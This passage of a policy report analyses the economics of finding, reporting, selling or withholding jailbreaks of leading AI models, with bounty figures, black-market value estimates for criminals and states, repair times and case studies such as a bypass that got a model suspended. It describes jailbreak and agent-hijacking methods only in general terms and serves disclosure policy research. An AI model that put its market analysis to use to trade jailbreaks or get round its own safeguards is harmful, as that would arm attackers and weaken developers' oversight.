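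The answers were also incomplete. Anthropic scored them by counting details that an unguarded model usually gives. Across the eight questions, the jailbroken answers scored on average about 69% as high as the unguarded ones. This probably understates what the jailbreaks could do, because participants moved on as soon as they passed a question. On the second question, the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher than the unguarded ones.

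The contest was easier than a real attack in two ways. Contestants had a grader to check their answers, while a criminal has none to confirm that instructions for a weapon are right. Anthropic also left its filters unchanged all week, though it could normally investigate suspicious users and repair weaknesses. But a real attacker can take longer than a week. Nobody cleared all eight questions until the last two days, when there were four successes, so a longer contest might well have produced more.

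### What an hour of searching pays

By May 2025 Anthropic was offering up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. It pointed out that a skilled person who found one in 50 hours would earn $520 an hour. That is excellent pay, but people deciding whether to start don't know if they will succeed.

Suppose all 339 participants had spent 50 hours each, four had succeeded, and Anthropic had paid each of the four $26,000. The expected pay would have been

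(4 ÷ 339) × $26,000 ÷ 50 ≈ $6 an hour

This is an illustration, since some participants put in far more effort than others and the contest had its own prizes. Participants actually spent about 3,700 hours in total, an average of 11 each, and Anthropic paid a total of $55,000 for the four winning entries.

| Who is counted | Reward | Hours | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person who succeeds | $26,000 bounty | 50 | $520 |
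| The four winning entries | $55,000 in prizes | About 200 | $275 |
| Everyone, at their actual effort | $55,000 in prizes | About 3,700 | $15 |
| Everyone, if each had spent 50 hours | $26,000 for each of four | 16,950 | $6 |

The $6 figure understates what people who persist can expect to earn. Nobody succeeded in under 33 hours, and the unsuccessful participants spent about 3,500 hours in total, so at most 106 of them can have spent that long. Adding the four who succeeded gives at most 110 persistent people, and a success rate of at least 3.6%. At 3.6%, someone who spends 50 hours can expect about $19 an hour from a $26,000 bounty.

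Ablon and Bogart assumed a salary of $150,000 for an exploit researcher, which comes to about $72 an hour. A bounty would have to be roughly $100,000 to match that at the contest's odds. Anthropic now offers $35,000 and OpenAI $50,000. The odds are worse if the developer pays in full only for truly universal jailbreaks, since the contest produced just one.

These hourly figures matter when someone is deciding whether to search for a jailbreak. Once they have found one, the hours are already spent, and they only have to compare the bounty with a buyer's offer. But low expected pay also affects who has a jailbreak to sell, because it leaves the search to hobbyists, people whose employer pays them anyway, and people who expect to get more than the bounty from somebody else.

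### How fast a repair ends a jailbreak

To test how well it could repair its filters, Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming into an older half and a newer half. It had a language model write variations on the older attacks, then trained a new filter on those variations. The new filter cut the share of successful attacks in the newer half from 11% to 0.53%.

If the halves were equal, about 880 prompts succeeded before retraining and 42 afterwards. A seller would want to know what the 42 had in common, but Anthropic didn't publish that breakdown. If they were random leftovers, a private jailbreak would probably stop working whenever Anthropic retrained its filters on somebody else's. If they came from a few unusual techniques, a seller who had one of those techniques could expect it to keep working. The attackers in the newer half also had no chance to adapt to the new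 filter, whereas real attackers would.

Building the new filter took 30 to 40 minutes and checking it took another hour or two, but putting it into service could take days. Anthropic therefore estimates that ordinary repairs take one to ten days, compared with weeks to months for deeper weaknesses. Retraining also increased the share of harmless questions that the filter wrongly blocked, from 17.9% to 21.5% on one set of difficult biology questions.

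Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, later acknowledged that the company had taken longer than it hoped to fix the jailbreaks it learned about privately, but gave no average time. Anthropic had also cut back the slower, after-the-fact monitoring that might have caught jailbreaks in use, because the results weren't actionable enough. Both facts suggest that jailbreaks keep working for longer than ten days, particularly if nobody reports them.

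However, Anthropic found that many jailbreaks exploit overlapping weaknesses, so fixing a known one may also disable others the company has never seen. Exploit owners face much the same risk, because routine software changes can disable their exploits. A buyer who understood this would hesitate to pay the full price upfront, even to a seller they trusted to keep quiet.

### The cost of breaking newer models

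Anthropic's later filters seem harder to beat, though the evidence is weaker than the headline result suggests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four successive versions, again with eight questions about weapons. Participants found four universal jailbreaks on the oldest version, which took 27 hours on average. They found one on the next version, which took 100 hours, and none on the last two.

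Testers attacked the final version, which guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, for about 1,736 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. The public challenge in 2025 produced only one truly universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours. If the new filters were only as strong as the ones in that challenge, testers would still have had about a 63% chance of finding none in 1,736 hours. The testers may have been more skilled this time, which would make the result more impressive, and the questions were different. The result alone doesn't establish that universal jailbreaks now take longer to find.

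Cunningham and colleagues also mention in a footnote that a small group of experts outside the bounty programme, using automated tools and a lot of effort, found universal jailbreaks for the third version that the bounty participants had missed. This case doesn't fit the assumption behind Anthropic's argument against a black market, that the many people looking for jailbreaks will usually find one before a seller can profit from it.

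Other companies' models have been easier to jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, using combinations of simple techniques that were already public. They also report a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, to help with cyberattacks. In 2026, then, finding a universal jailbreak took anywhere from less than a day's work to more work than most skilled people were willing to do, depending on the developer and the subject.

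Contest prizes have grown as well. In October 2026 Gray Swan, a company that tests models for AI developers, opened a contest with $300,000 in prizes. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, names Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI as sponsors. Participants try to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in material the agents will read. The contest therefore pays for what this report calls model vulnerabilities rather than jailbreaks, and these are the findings that most resemble ordinary exploits.

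Gray Swan's online community has about 15,000 members, so the prize fund averages $20 per member. Most members won't compete seriously. If 300 did, the average prize would be $1,000, and most of them would presumably still win little or nothing. Strong performers can also get invited to paid testing work, which may be worth more than a prize and gives them a reason to stay on good terms with developers.

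Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that clever participants in its first contest, in September 2024, could usually jailbreak even the best-defended models within about a day. Models have since become much more robust, and setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill, so fewer people are able and willing to do it. Fredrikson sells testing services, so he has an interest in describing the work as hard, but the claim fits Anthropic's results.

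A smaller pool of finders has two opposite effects on withholding. With fewer people searching, a private discovery is likely to stay private for longer, which makes it worth more to a buyer. But developers can also identify and hire the capable people more easily. As phones became harder to break into, working exploits became rarer and brokers' offers rose into the millions. If the same happens with jailbreaks, a developer that improves its filters will have to raise its bounty to keep up with the price of the few that remain.

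### What a jailbreak might be worth to three buyers

Nobody has published a reliable price for a private, high-quality jailbreak of a leading model. A rough estimate is still possible if every assumption is visible. Take a jailbreak that gets a model to help with hacking, and let its value to a buyer be

monthly gain × share unavailable elsewhere × months it works

The monthly gain is what the buyer would make or save by using the model without restrictions. The second term removes the part of that gain the buyer could get anyway, mainly from an open-weight model. Anthropic's severity scale for hacking jailbreaks uses the same idea, and according to SecurityBrief UK, a large enough saving in an attacker's time, expertise or resources also counts.

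The middle estimate assumes that 25% of the gain is unavailable elsewhere and that the jailbreak works for one month. The low estimate uses 10% and one week, and the high estimate uses 50% and three months. All three ignore the buyer's risk of arrest and assume that nobody else is using the jailbreak. The monthly gains are as follows:

- **Petty criminal, $300:** the model saves 20 hours a month of writing scam messages and simple code, at $15 an hour.
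- **Ransomware group, $100,000:** the group collects $400,000 a month in ransoms, and the model raises that by a quarter.
- **State, $1 million:** the model lets an intelligence service build one extra zero-click phone chain every five months, at the $5 million Crowdfense would pay for it.

| Buyer | Low | Middle | High | Middle estimate compared with a $35,000 bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petty criminal | $8 | $75 | $450 | $34,925 less |
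| Ransomware group | $2,500 | $25,000 | $150,000 | $10,000 less |
| State | $25,000 | $250,000 | $1.5 million | $215,000 more |

The $35,000 is Anthropic's top reward for a biological jailbreak. Its programme for hacking jailbreaks pays nothing, so the gap in pay is currently the jailbreak's full value to each of these three buyers. If Anthropic extended the biology bounty to hacking, a determined state would still outbid it, but it would easily outbid petty criminals and probably a typical ransomware group, especially since a finder would rarely get the full value from a buyer.

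The estimate for the petty criminal is the most trustworthy, because $75 falls within the range that forum sellers charge. The figures for the ransomware group are mostly guesswork. No data supports the assumption that a model raises the group's income by a quarter, and a gang that collects ten times as much would value the jailbreak at ten times as much. The estimate for the state starts from a real broker's price, but the extra phone chain every five months is invented. A state with a good model of its own, or with lawful access to an unrestricted one, might value the jailbreak at nothing.

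Everyone is uncertain about the share unavailable elsewhere, which depends partly on how much the jailbreak damages the model. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4 and tested it on graduate-level science questions. It answered 74.2% correctly without an attack, 49% under one attack, and 32.3% under the other, which is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A buyer might do better with an undamaged open-weight model, in which case the jailbreak has no value.

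The higher figures may also become more realistic. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest simulated network the AI Security Institute had built to test hacking skills. A model that good could save a ransomware group far more labour than one that only writes convincing emails. Developers try to block such uses; Anthropic, for instance, lists ransomware and data theft among the requests that Fable 5's filters should stop. A group that wants this help from a leading model therefore needs a jailbreak or someone else's less restricted account.

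A sensible buyer won't pay much more for a jailbreak than it would cost to find another, however valuable it is. The public challenge gives a rough idea of that cost. It took 3,700 hours of work, which would cost $370,000 at $100 an hour, and produced one truly universal jailbreak. Counting all four successful entries, the cost was about $92,500 each. The state in the middle estimate would pay up to $250,000 if it needed a universal jailbreak, but would do better to hire its own testers if a less general one was enough.

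Those costs are for breaking filters against chemical weapons, and safeguards against hacking may be much weaker. If a hacking jailbreak normally took an expert six hours at $100 an hour, it would cost $600, and even a state would have little reason to pay a stranger $250,000 for one, except to save time or avoid attracting attention. So the gap between bounty and market price may depend more on how well the developer has defended the model than on how rich the buyer is.

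Until April 2026, the contractor system that ran without filters was a cheaper alternative to a biological jailbreak. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had access to it.

### Anthropic's promise to compare its bounty with the market

In May 2025, Anthropic undertook to watch for jailbreaks worth more than its bounty, explaining that such a gap "may undermine the efficacy of the bug bounty program". It planned to have its hired monitors look for sales and to count the programme's active participants.

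If Anthropic learned of a change that seriously weakened its safety case, the undertaking required only that a senior official investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. Anthropic suggested raising the bounty, recruiting more researchers or redesigning the programme to fit "current market dynamics", but did not commit to any of these.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute a stronger statement to the company. They say Anthropic wrote that a lack of legitimate, well-paid ways to report jailbreaks is itself a risk, because it may give a malicious researcher an incentive to sell on a black market. The closest passage in the May 2025 report, about the bounty losing its efficacy, implies that a finder might prefer a better-paying buyer. But that passage concerns the size of the reward, and doesn't mention people who have no reporting channel or who reject its secrecy terms. Their version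 is a reasonable extension of Anthropic's argument, but it shouldn't count as an admission by the company that poor channels are driving finders to sell.

Anthropic repeated the promise to monitor the market in February 2026, but without the 30-day deadline or the list of possible responses. By then it was offering bounties of up to $45,000 and had averaged more than 100 active participants a month since May 2025. It didn't present the higher bounty as a reaction to market prices. The programme's current terms give a maximum of $35,000, so the reward appears to have fallen since.

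Anthropic's monitors had found no universal jailbreaks for sale or in circulation, including in the private spaces they tried to enter. Anthropic admitted that it couldn't tell whether there were none or the monitors had failed to get into the right places. In 2025 it had predicted that effective public jailbreaks would be available for up to one day in every five to ten. It had since gone more than six months without seeing one. That is good evidence about public jailbreaks, but the same monitors wouldn't see a private sale to a state, which on the estimates above is the sale most likely to pay more than the bounty.

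Anthropic has a more direct way to limit what such a buyer gets. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, says Anthropic plans to make its internal testers better at finding jailbreaks than all its bounty participants combined by the time its models can greatly speed up AI research. If it succeeds, it will find and fix more jailbreaks before anyone can sell them, and those that outsiders keep private will stop working sooner. That would lower the price of jailbreaks even if Anthropic didn't know what buyers were paying.

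## Case reports: what finders did with what they found

Bounties and buyers' offers played little part in the best-known AI cases of 2025 and 2026. One finder reported a jailbreak without payment, a company reported one to the US government, and a well-known jailbreaker announced one but withheld it.

### An email to xAI

Rich Barton-Cooper found a universal jailbreak by accident in September 2025, while working on a different safety project. It took two or three hours to get it working reliably on one model. After about three days of testing, it had worked on three of the four leading models of the time without being adjusted for each one.

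Barton-Cooper could have looked for a buyer, applied to a bounty programme and accepted its secrecy terms, or said nothing. Many jailbreakers post their findings on X, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider this unsafe when the jailbreak is powerful and still works.

Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) in October with partly blacked-out screenshots of instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

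xAI paid no bounty for the report and gave no credit because it didn't answer, so both terms on the reporting side of the earlier inequality were zero. Barton-Cooper reported anyway, so some finders will report out of conscience alone, though they may not do it again.

xAI's silence also made it harder for Barton-Cooper to decide what to do next, because the company had neither announced a fix nor agreed to a publication date. Barton-Cooper eventually published a general description of the jailbreak without the prompt.

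xAI may have acted on the email without saying so. Its Grok 4 model was among the easiest to jailbreak in the autumn of 2025, and later Grok models resisted the same jailbreak much better. But a general improvement in safeguards would have had the same effect, and nobody has confirmed a connection.

Better contacts don't fully solve the problem. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, works with several developers and knows people at others. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, developers listen to it, but they dispute how serious its findings are, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee they will act.

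### How a bypass took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only a few trusted partners could use, but much stronger safeguards against hacking requests. Researchers at Amazon found a way past those safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the model identified a number of software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one.

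Amazon called administration officials about the bypass on Thursday night, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. At least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon could have taken the bypass to Anthropic alone, since it is a major investor in the company and one of its partners in defensive security work. It could also have published the bypass or kept it quiet.

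Amazon hasn't explained its choice. A spokesperson told Axios that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks, and that it doesn't discuss the details. That is hard to reconcile with Axios's report that Amazon made the call.

On Friday morning officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without saying what the threat was. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The US government had never used export controls to restrict an AI model before, according to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026).

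### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic disputed the order the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The demonstration it reviewed turned up a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic argued that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, recalling models over such findings would stop nearly all new releases.

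Over the next two weeks Anthropic checked whether weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done. Several models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tried could reproduce the exploit code, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. These results would make the bypass a CJS-0 on the severity scale Anthropic drafted afterwards.

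These tests are good evidence that an attacker would have gained nothing from the answers Amazon obtained. They are weaker evidence about what else the bypass could have produced, since researchers who have proved their point have little reason to keep going. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the hacking abilities unique to Mythos, but the company was assessing its own product.

Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained.

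Officials disagreed. CNAS reports that the administration called the source of the finding a "highly credible trusted partner". An official told Axios that no other available model had reached the standard set by Mythos, so none posed the same threat. This is the administration's best argument, because if the bypass had unlocked everything the underlying model could do, attackers would have had help that no other model could give them. On Friday afternoon, officials couldn't rule out that it had.

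They also complained about Anthropic's manner. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic was "overly confident" and had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access. CNAS partly supports this, reporting that the order came after Anthropic did not immediately do either. But Anthropic had 90 minutes and no details, so it couldn't have repaired much.

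CNAS, writing while Fable 5 was still offline, treated the severity as unresolved and blamed this on the lack of a standing process to assess it. It recommends that two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency, reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on other companies' models. They would then judge how many kinds of request it works on, whether it still works in long conversations and autonomous tasks, how dangerous the answers are, and how easily other people could obtain it. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is close to what CNAS recommends, and officials might never have issued the order if they had made that comparison first.

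Another jailbreak of Fable 5 caused no such trouble. Within hours, the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak that worked in single exchanges, and within days it had extended the jailbreak to longer tasks that the model carries out autonomously, according to the document Anthropic published with the model, which CNAS cites. By CNAS's criteria, working on longer tasks makes a jailbreak more serious, though the Institute's jailbreak may have unlocked nothing very dangerous. The Institute was one of the testers Anthropic worked with before the release, while Amazon's finding reached senior officials two days after the release, so how a finding is disclosed may matter as much as how serious it is.

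The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often, which inconveniences ordinary programmers to guard against something Anthropic regards as routine defensive work.

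The settlement wasn't purely technical. Earlier in the dispute, Willison (2026) quoted a report in which a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested an "attitude fix" might be enough.

### What a finding can be worth without a buyer

Nobody bought the Amazon bypass, and according to Anthropic it was useless to an attacker, but it still kept a leading model off the market for more than two weeks.

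Suppose such a suspension costs a developer $10 million a day in sales, and one rival picks up a fifth of this. Over the 18 days between the order and its lifting, the rival would gain $36 million, four times Crowdfense's top offer of $9 million for a phone exploit. The sales figures are invented, but they don't have to be very large for the rival to profit more from reporting a jailbreak to the government than from selling it.

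Nothing suggests that Amazon acted for this reason. It had invested heavily in Anthropic and offered Fable 5 to its own cloud customers, so it stood to lose from the suspension. Axios doesn't name the other five companies, so it's impossible to judge their interests. A company can benefit from reporting a danger and still be sincerely worried about it.

A finding that could get a model suspended gives its holder power over the developer too. A finder who demanded money not to tell officials would be committing extortion, but a developer could lawfully get much the same protection by offering a large bounty with a strict non-disclosure agreement. After Fable 5, developers have more reason to pay for jailbreaks and keep them secret.

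Developers may also become less willing to look for flaws. A company that expects a ban if a flaw becomes known might commission fewer outside tests or classify more of its jailbreaks as minor. One person familiar with the matter described the order to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime" and predicted that companies would avoid crossing the White House. They could do that by reporting everything promptly or by limiting what they have to report.

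So far Anthropic has mostly become more open to reports. Besides its unpaid programme for hacking jailbreaks, it announced a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. It also promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards it builds in response. This makes it harder for Anthropic to hide a serious jailbreak, but could make some finders less willing to report one to the company.

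### Pliny's unpublished jailbreak

In July 2026, soon after Fable 5 returned, the pseudonymous jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator announced a universal jailbreak but did not publish it, partly out of fear that publication would lead to further bans on models. The decision was notable because Pliny is known for publishing jailbreaks, including one that worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

Nobody seems to have published an independent test of the claim. Outsiders can't reproduce a jailbreak they haven't seen, though Pliny could have let a trusted tester choose the questions and inspect the answers without revealing the method. Pliny's record makes the claim believable, but even an honest finder can overestimate how well a jailbreak works. Announcing a jailbreak without releasing it also attracts attention and takes almost no effort.

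If Pliny kept the jailbreak from the public but told the developer privately, this was close to ordinary coordinated disclosure rather than withholding. But the fear of bans is also a reason not to report privately. Someone who finds a serious jailbreak of an Anthropic model now knows that the company has promised to tell the government about it, so a private email could lead to the same events as a public post.

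A larger bounty wouldn't do much for a finder who fears that reporting a minor jailbreak would get a model banned. The reward, whether $35,000 or $50,000, goes to one person, while a ban takes the model away from everyone, including the finder and other researchers. A predictable government response, like the one CNAS proposes, would probably do more. If finders could expect officials to test a jailbreak before acting, they would have less reason to fear a ban over a minor one.

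The fear of bans is also a convenient reason. A jailbreaker needs models to work on, and a jailbreak keeps working if the developer never hears about it. Pliny may have been sincere, but a finder who wanted to keep a jailbreak for private use could give the same explanation.

### An aggrieved researcher and Microsoft's unpatched flaws

The AI finders had no established market to sell to. A researcher who found flaws in Windows did, and turned it down.

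In April 2026 someone calling themselves Nightmare Eclipse began publishing unpatched Windows flaws with working exploit code, and had published six by late May. The Record's *Microsoft calls zero-day releases ‘never justifiable’ as researcher threatens to drop more* reports the researcher's complaints that Microsoft had deleted the account used for reporting flaws, withheld bounty payments and removed the researcher's name from at least one advisory. "I could have made some insane cash selling this," the researcher wrote, adding that no amount of money would get in the way of the campaign against Microsoft.

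The researcher may have exaggerated how much money was involved. Several of the later exploits only help someone who already has access to the computer, so they would sell for much less than a zero-click phone chain. Still, brokers and criminals buy Windows exploits, so the researcher could probably have made a sale of some kind.

Microsoft's *A shared responsibility* (2026) states that nobody gave the company details of the flaws before their release, but the researcher claims to have reported them, along with exploit code, according to *Accusation, Trust, and the Future of Vulnerability Disclosure* (Simpson, 2026). Microsoft disabled the researcher's account on its reporting portal, as SecurityWeek reported, but says anyone may still submit flaws, whatever their history with the company.

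In September the researcher came forward as Abdelhamid Naceri. *Windows Zero-Days* (Burnel, 2026) reports Naceri's claim to have worked for Microsoft's security response centre, the team that handles outside reports, and then been fired. That history would set Naceri apart from a typical freelancer who loses patience with a slow bounty programme.

Publication did damage. By late May, attackers had exploited three of the six flaws, and all three were on the US government's list of flaws known to be exploited. By comparison, only 85 of the more than 35,000 software flaws published in the first half of 2026 (0.24%) had reached that list, according to an analysis cited in The Record's *Microsoft smashes Patch Tuesday record for second successive month*. Half of Naceri's first six reached it, a rate about 200 times as high. Part of the difference comes from the choice of flaws, since most published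 flaws are of little use to an attacker, but free working code must account for some of it.

Publication also led vendors to fix some flaws. After Naceri released an exploit for Microsoft's Defender security software in June, Microsoft issued a fix on 8 July without waiting for its regular monthly update. Naceri then claimed that the fix had introduced a new problem.

Microsoft called the first six releases "never justifiable" and mentioned its Digital Crimes Unit, which brings cases against criminals and those who help them. Many security researchers took this as a threat. Simpson reports that Microsoft later said it did not intend to pursue people for conducting or publishing security research.

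If Microsoft meant to discourage Naceri, it failed. TechRadar's *Microsoft's nemesis returns* counted ten zero-days by 13 August. *Nightmare Eclipse Drops New Microsoft Defender Exploit After Revealing Identity* (Kovacs, 2026) reported another Defender exploit in September, and *Nightmare Eclipse Drops Windows Zero-Day Exploit ‘SignDrop’* (Arghire, 2026) reported one more on 13 November.

Threats may work better on researchers who are less angry, but they may lead those researchers to keep flaws to themselves. Moussouris, who designed Microsoft's first bounty programme, called non-disclosure "far worse" than publishing a zero-day and said that threats from companies encourage non-disclosure. Microsoft at least learns about a flaw when Naceri publishes it. If a frightened researcher keeps quiet, the flaw stays open and nobody learns that the threat played a part.

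Naceri and Barton-Cooper each say that a company failed to deal with them properly, but Naceri published exploit code while Barton-Cooper kept the prompt private. Their histories differ too much to say why they acted differently. If someone did publish an AI finding in anger, the developer of a hosted model could at least respond faster than Microsoft.

### Why sales and silence rarely become cases

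A survey can show ordinary behaviour better than a handful of disputes. Simpson cites one by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, in which 92% of security researchers said they had taken part in some form of coordinated disclosure. Most didn't expect money for it, but 70% expected regular updates. The threat of legal action was a reason 60% gave for why they might refuse to work with a company.

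Based on these figures, answering Barton-Cooper's email would have been an easy way for xAI to encourage more reports. But the survey covers software researchers. People who sell to brokers also have little reason to answer questions about disclosure, so the real share who report is probably lower than 92%.

The same bias is stronger in public cases. Finders who publish are visible by definition, and those who report to the company may talk about it later, particularly if the company behaved badly. Sellers, their customers and hoarders usually gain by staying silent.

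To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose finders make 100 serious discoveries. They report 60, publish 20, and withhold 20 by selling ten and quietly keeping ten. All the published discoveries become public cases, along with one in five of those reported and one in a hundred of those withheld. An observer would expect to see about 32 cases, fewer than one of which would involve withholding. The chance of seeing no withheld discoveries would be 82% (0.99 to the power of 20).

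If nobody ever withheld anything, that chance would be 100%. The two situations look almost the same from outside, so the lack of a known sale of a serious jailbreak is only slight evidence that sales don't happen. The cases are more useful for showing what is possible. Barton-Cooper's email shows that a developer can leave a report of a chemical weapons jailbreak without a proper answer, but not how often finders in the same position give up or sell.

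Reports that ended badly are also overrepresented. *Research Threats*, an archive kept by disclose.io, lists 75 confirmed legal threats against researchers as of July 2026. An archive of threats would not include reports that went smoothly, and Microsoft alone works with hundreds of researchers every year, by its own account.

Hidden exploits sometimes come to light, usually because something goes wrong. An intruder revealed that Toropov had sold exploits to Hacking Team, and a prosecution revealed Williams's sales. In July 2026, a lawsuit drew attention to an iPhone exploit called usbliter8. The suit accused a researcher of stealing valuable trade secrets, and a judge ordered the exploit taken down (Chawake, 2026, *usbliter8 lawsuit forces ‘unpatchable’ iPhone hack offline*). If the accusation is right, somebody had been keeping the exploit as a commercial secret until the researcher released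 it.

Such accidents can take years to happen. The leak came about two years after Toropov's first sale to Hacking Team, and Williams was sentenced three or four years after the first theft. If somebody sold a jailbreak of Fable 5 privately in the summer of 2026, a similar delay would keep the sale hidden until 2028 or later.

Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks, so its staff could notice an unreported jailbreak sooner. They would see only the account that used it, though, and might never learn whether the account's owner had bought or discovered the method.

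## Dangerous capabilities kept quiet by developers, insiders and governments

A developer's testers usually learn what a model can do before outsiders do. Contractors, evaluators and government officials may hear next, sometimes before the public release. Any of them can keep a dangerous capability quiet and use it themselves, so they may not need a buyer to profit from it.

### What a seller could offer in place of a capability

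A seller needs something the buyer can't reproduce from a description. An exploit seller can describe what an exploit does and still have working code to deliver, but describing a dangerous capability gives most of it away.

A seller might offer the method for eliciting the capability. Some abilities appear only when a model has the right tools and runs many times. Anthropic's scan of OpenBSD with Mythos Preview took a thousand runs. The run that found one critical bug cost less than $50, but nobody knew beforehand which run it would be. A buyer would want the software that manages the runs and discards false alarms, but wouldn't pay more than a competent team would charge to write it.

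Access to an unreleased model is worth more, but only while the model is ahead. If a state gains $1 million a month from it, as in the earlier invented example, and other models catch up within six to eighteen months, access is worth at most $6–18 million on the first day and less every month after that. The buyer also has to send queries through the developer's servers, where staff could notice them and close the account. A buyer of stolen weights avoids this problem by running the copy privately.

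Someone with access to a model like Mythos Preview might profit most by selling the exploits it writes. The model turned a known Linux flaw into an exploit that takes full control of a computer, in under a day and for less than $2,000. That exploit would fetch little because the flaw was already public, but the model also finds new flaws. Brokers already buy exploits and wouldn't need to know that an AI had written them, so nobody watching for AI findings would notice the sales.

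This wouldn't work for biology. The model's output would be instructions that few people want and even fewer can check.

### Why a developer might stay silent

Fear of lawsuits may discourage developers from acknowledging jailbreak reports, and the same fear applies to their own testers' findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that this fear could deter developers from recording risks at all.

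An example with invented numbers shows how strong the incentive could be. A model has a 1% chance of contributing to $1 billion of harm, and without any written warning the developer has a 30% chance of losing the resulting lawsuit. Its expected liability is $3 million (1% × 30% × $1 billion). Investigating the danger and fixing part of it would halve the chance of harm, but the written record would double the chance of losing, so the expected liability would still be $3 million (0.5% × 60% × $1 billion). The expected harm to the public would fall from $10 million to $5 million, but the developer would save nothing on liability and would have to pay for the investigation.

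But staying silent is also legally risky. An outsider's email or a worried message between colleagues is a record, even if nobody writes a formal memo. A court might also decide that a careful developer would have investigated. If ignoring the signs raised the developer's chance of losing in court to 70%, the expected cost would be $7 million for staying silent and only $3 million for investigating. The argument depends on how courts treat a developer that chose not to look.

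Limiting liability would make it less legally risky for developers to keep records, but it would also reduce how much money they save by preventing harm. Anthropic lobbied against the liability bill that OpenAI at first supported, and an Anthropic spokesperson called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

Developers have other reasons to stay silent. Announcing a dangerous capability invites questions about why the company built the model, and since the Fable 5 suspension a developer also has to consider that officials might take the product off the market. Competitors learn from an announcement what is achievable, and attackers may learn what to try. The concern about attackers is strongest when the model is already public and the developer cannot quickly block the capability.

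### Why Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's capability

In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed Mythos Preview's hacking skill, which it could have kept secret, in a 244-page document about the model. It gave only selected organisations access to the model itself.

Anthropic needed help from partners such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation to repair the thousands of serious flaws the model had found. These partners know their own code well enough to tell whether a repair removes the cause of a flaw without breaking something else. Even with their help, Anthropic had to hire security contractors to check the reports, and it said it might have to relax its requirements for human review.

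Restricting the model also made the announcement safer, because attackers learned that such a model was possible but couldn't use this one. Anthropic may also have gained commercially, since describing a model as too capable to release is good advertising, and outsiders had reason to be sceptical until somebody else tested it. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview and found that it could carry out multi-stage attacks and exploit flaws on its own. The institute had shown this only on small, weakly defended networks, so it was still unclear how the model would perform against active defenders.

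Mythos Preview is a favourable case for openness because defenders could use the same capability to find and repair flaws. A developer that discovered a new biological capability would have less to gain from announcing it publicly, because vaccines and treatments take far longer to prepare than software patches, and attackers might learn from the announcement which approach works. The developer could still tell a health agency privately, but the public wouldn't necessarily know if any developer has done so.

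### What outside evaluators saw and the public didn't

Outside evaluators can check what a developer leaves out of its public statements. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has reviewed several parts of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims the company didn't intend. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither.

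Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, and they gave less weight to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The public version had the same conclusion as the full report, but Anthropic had left out examples that made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

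Anthropic has since given METR much more access. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff could use internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as its own risk team, with company hardware and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

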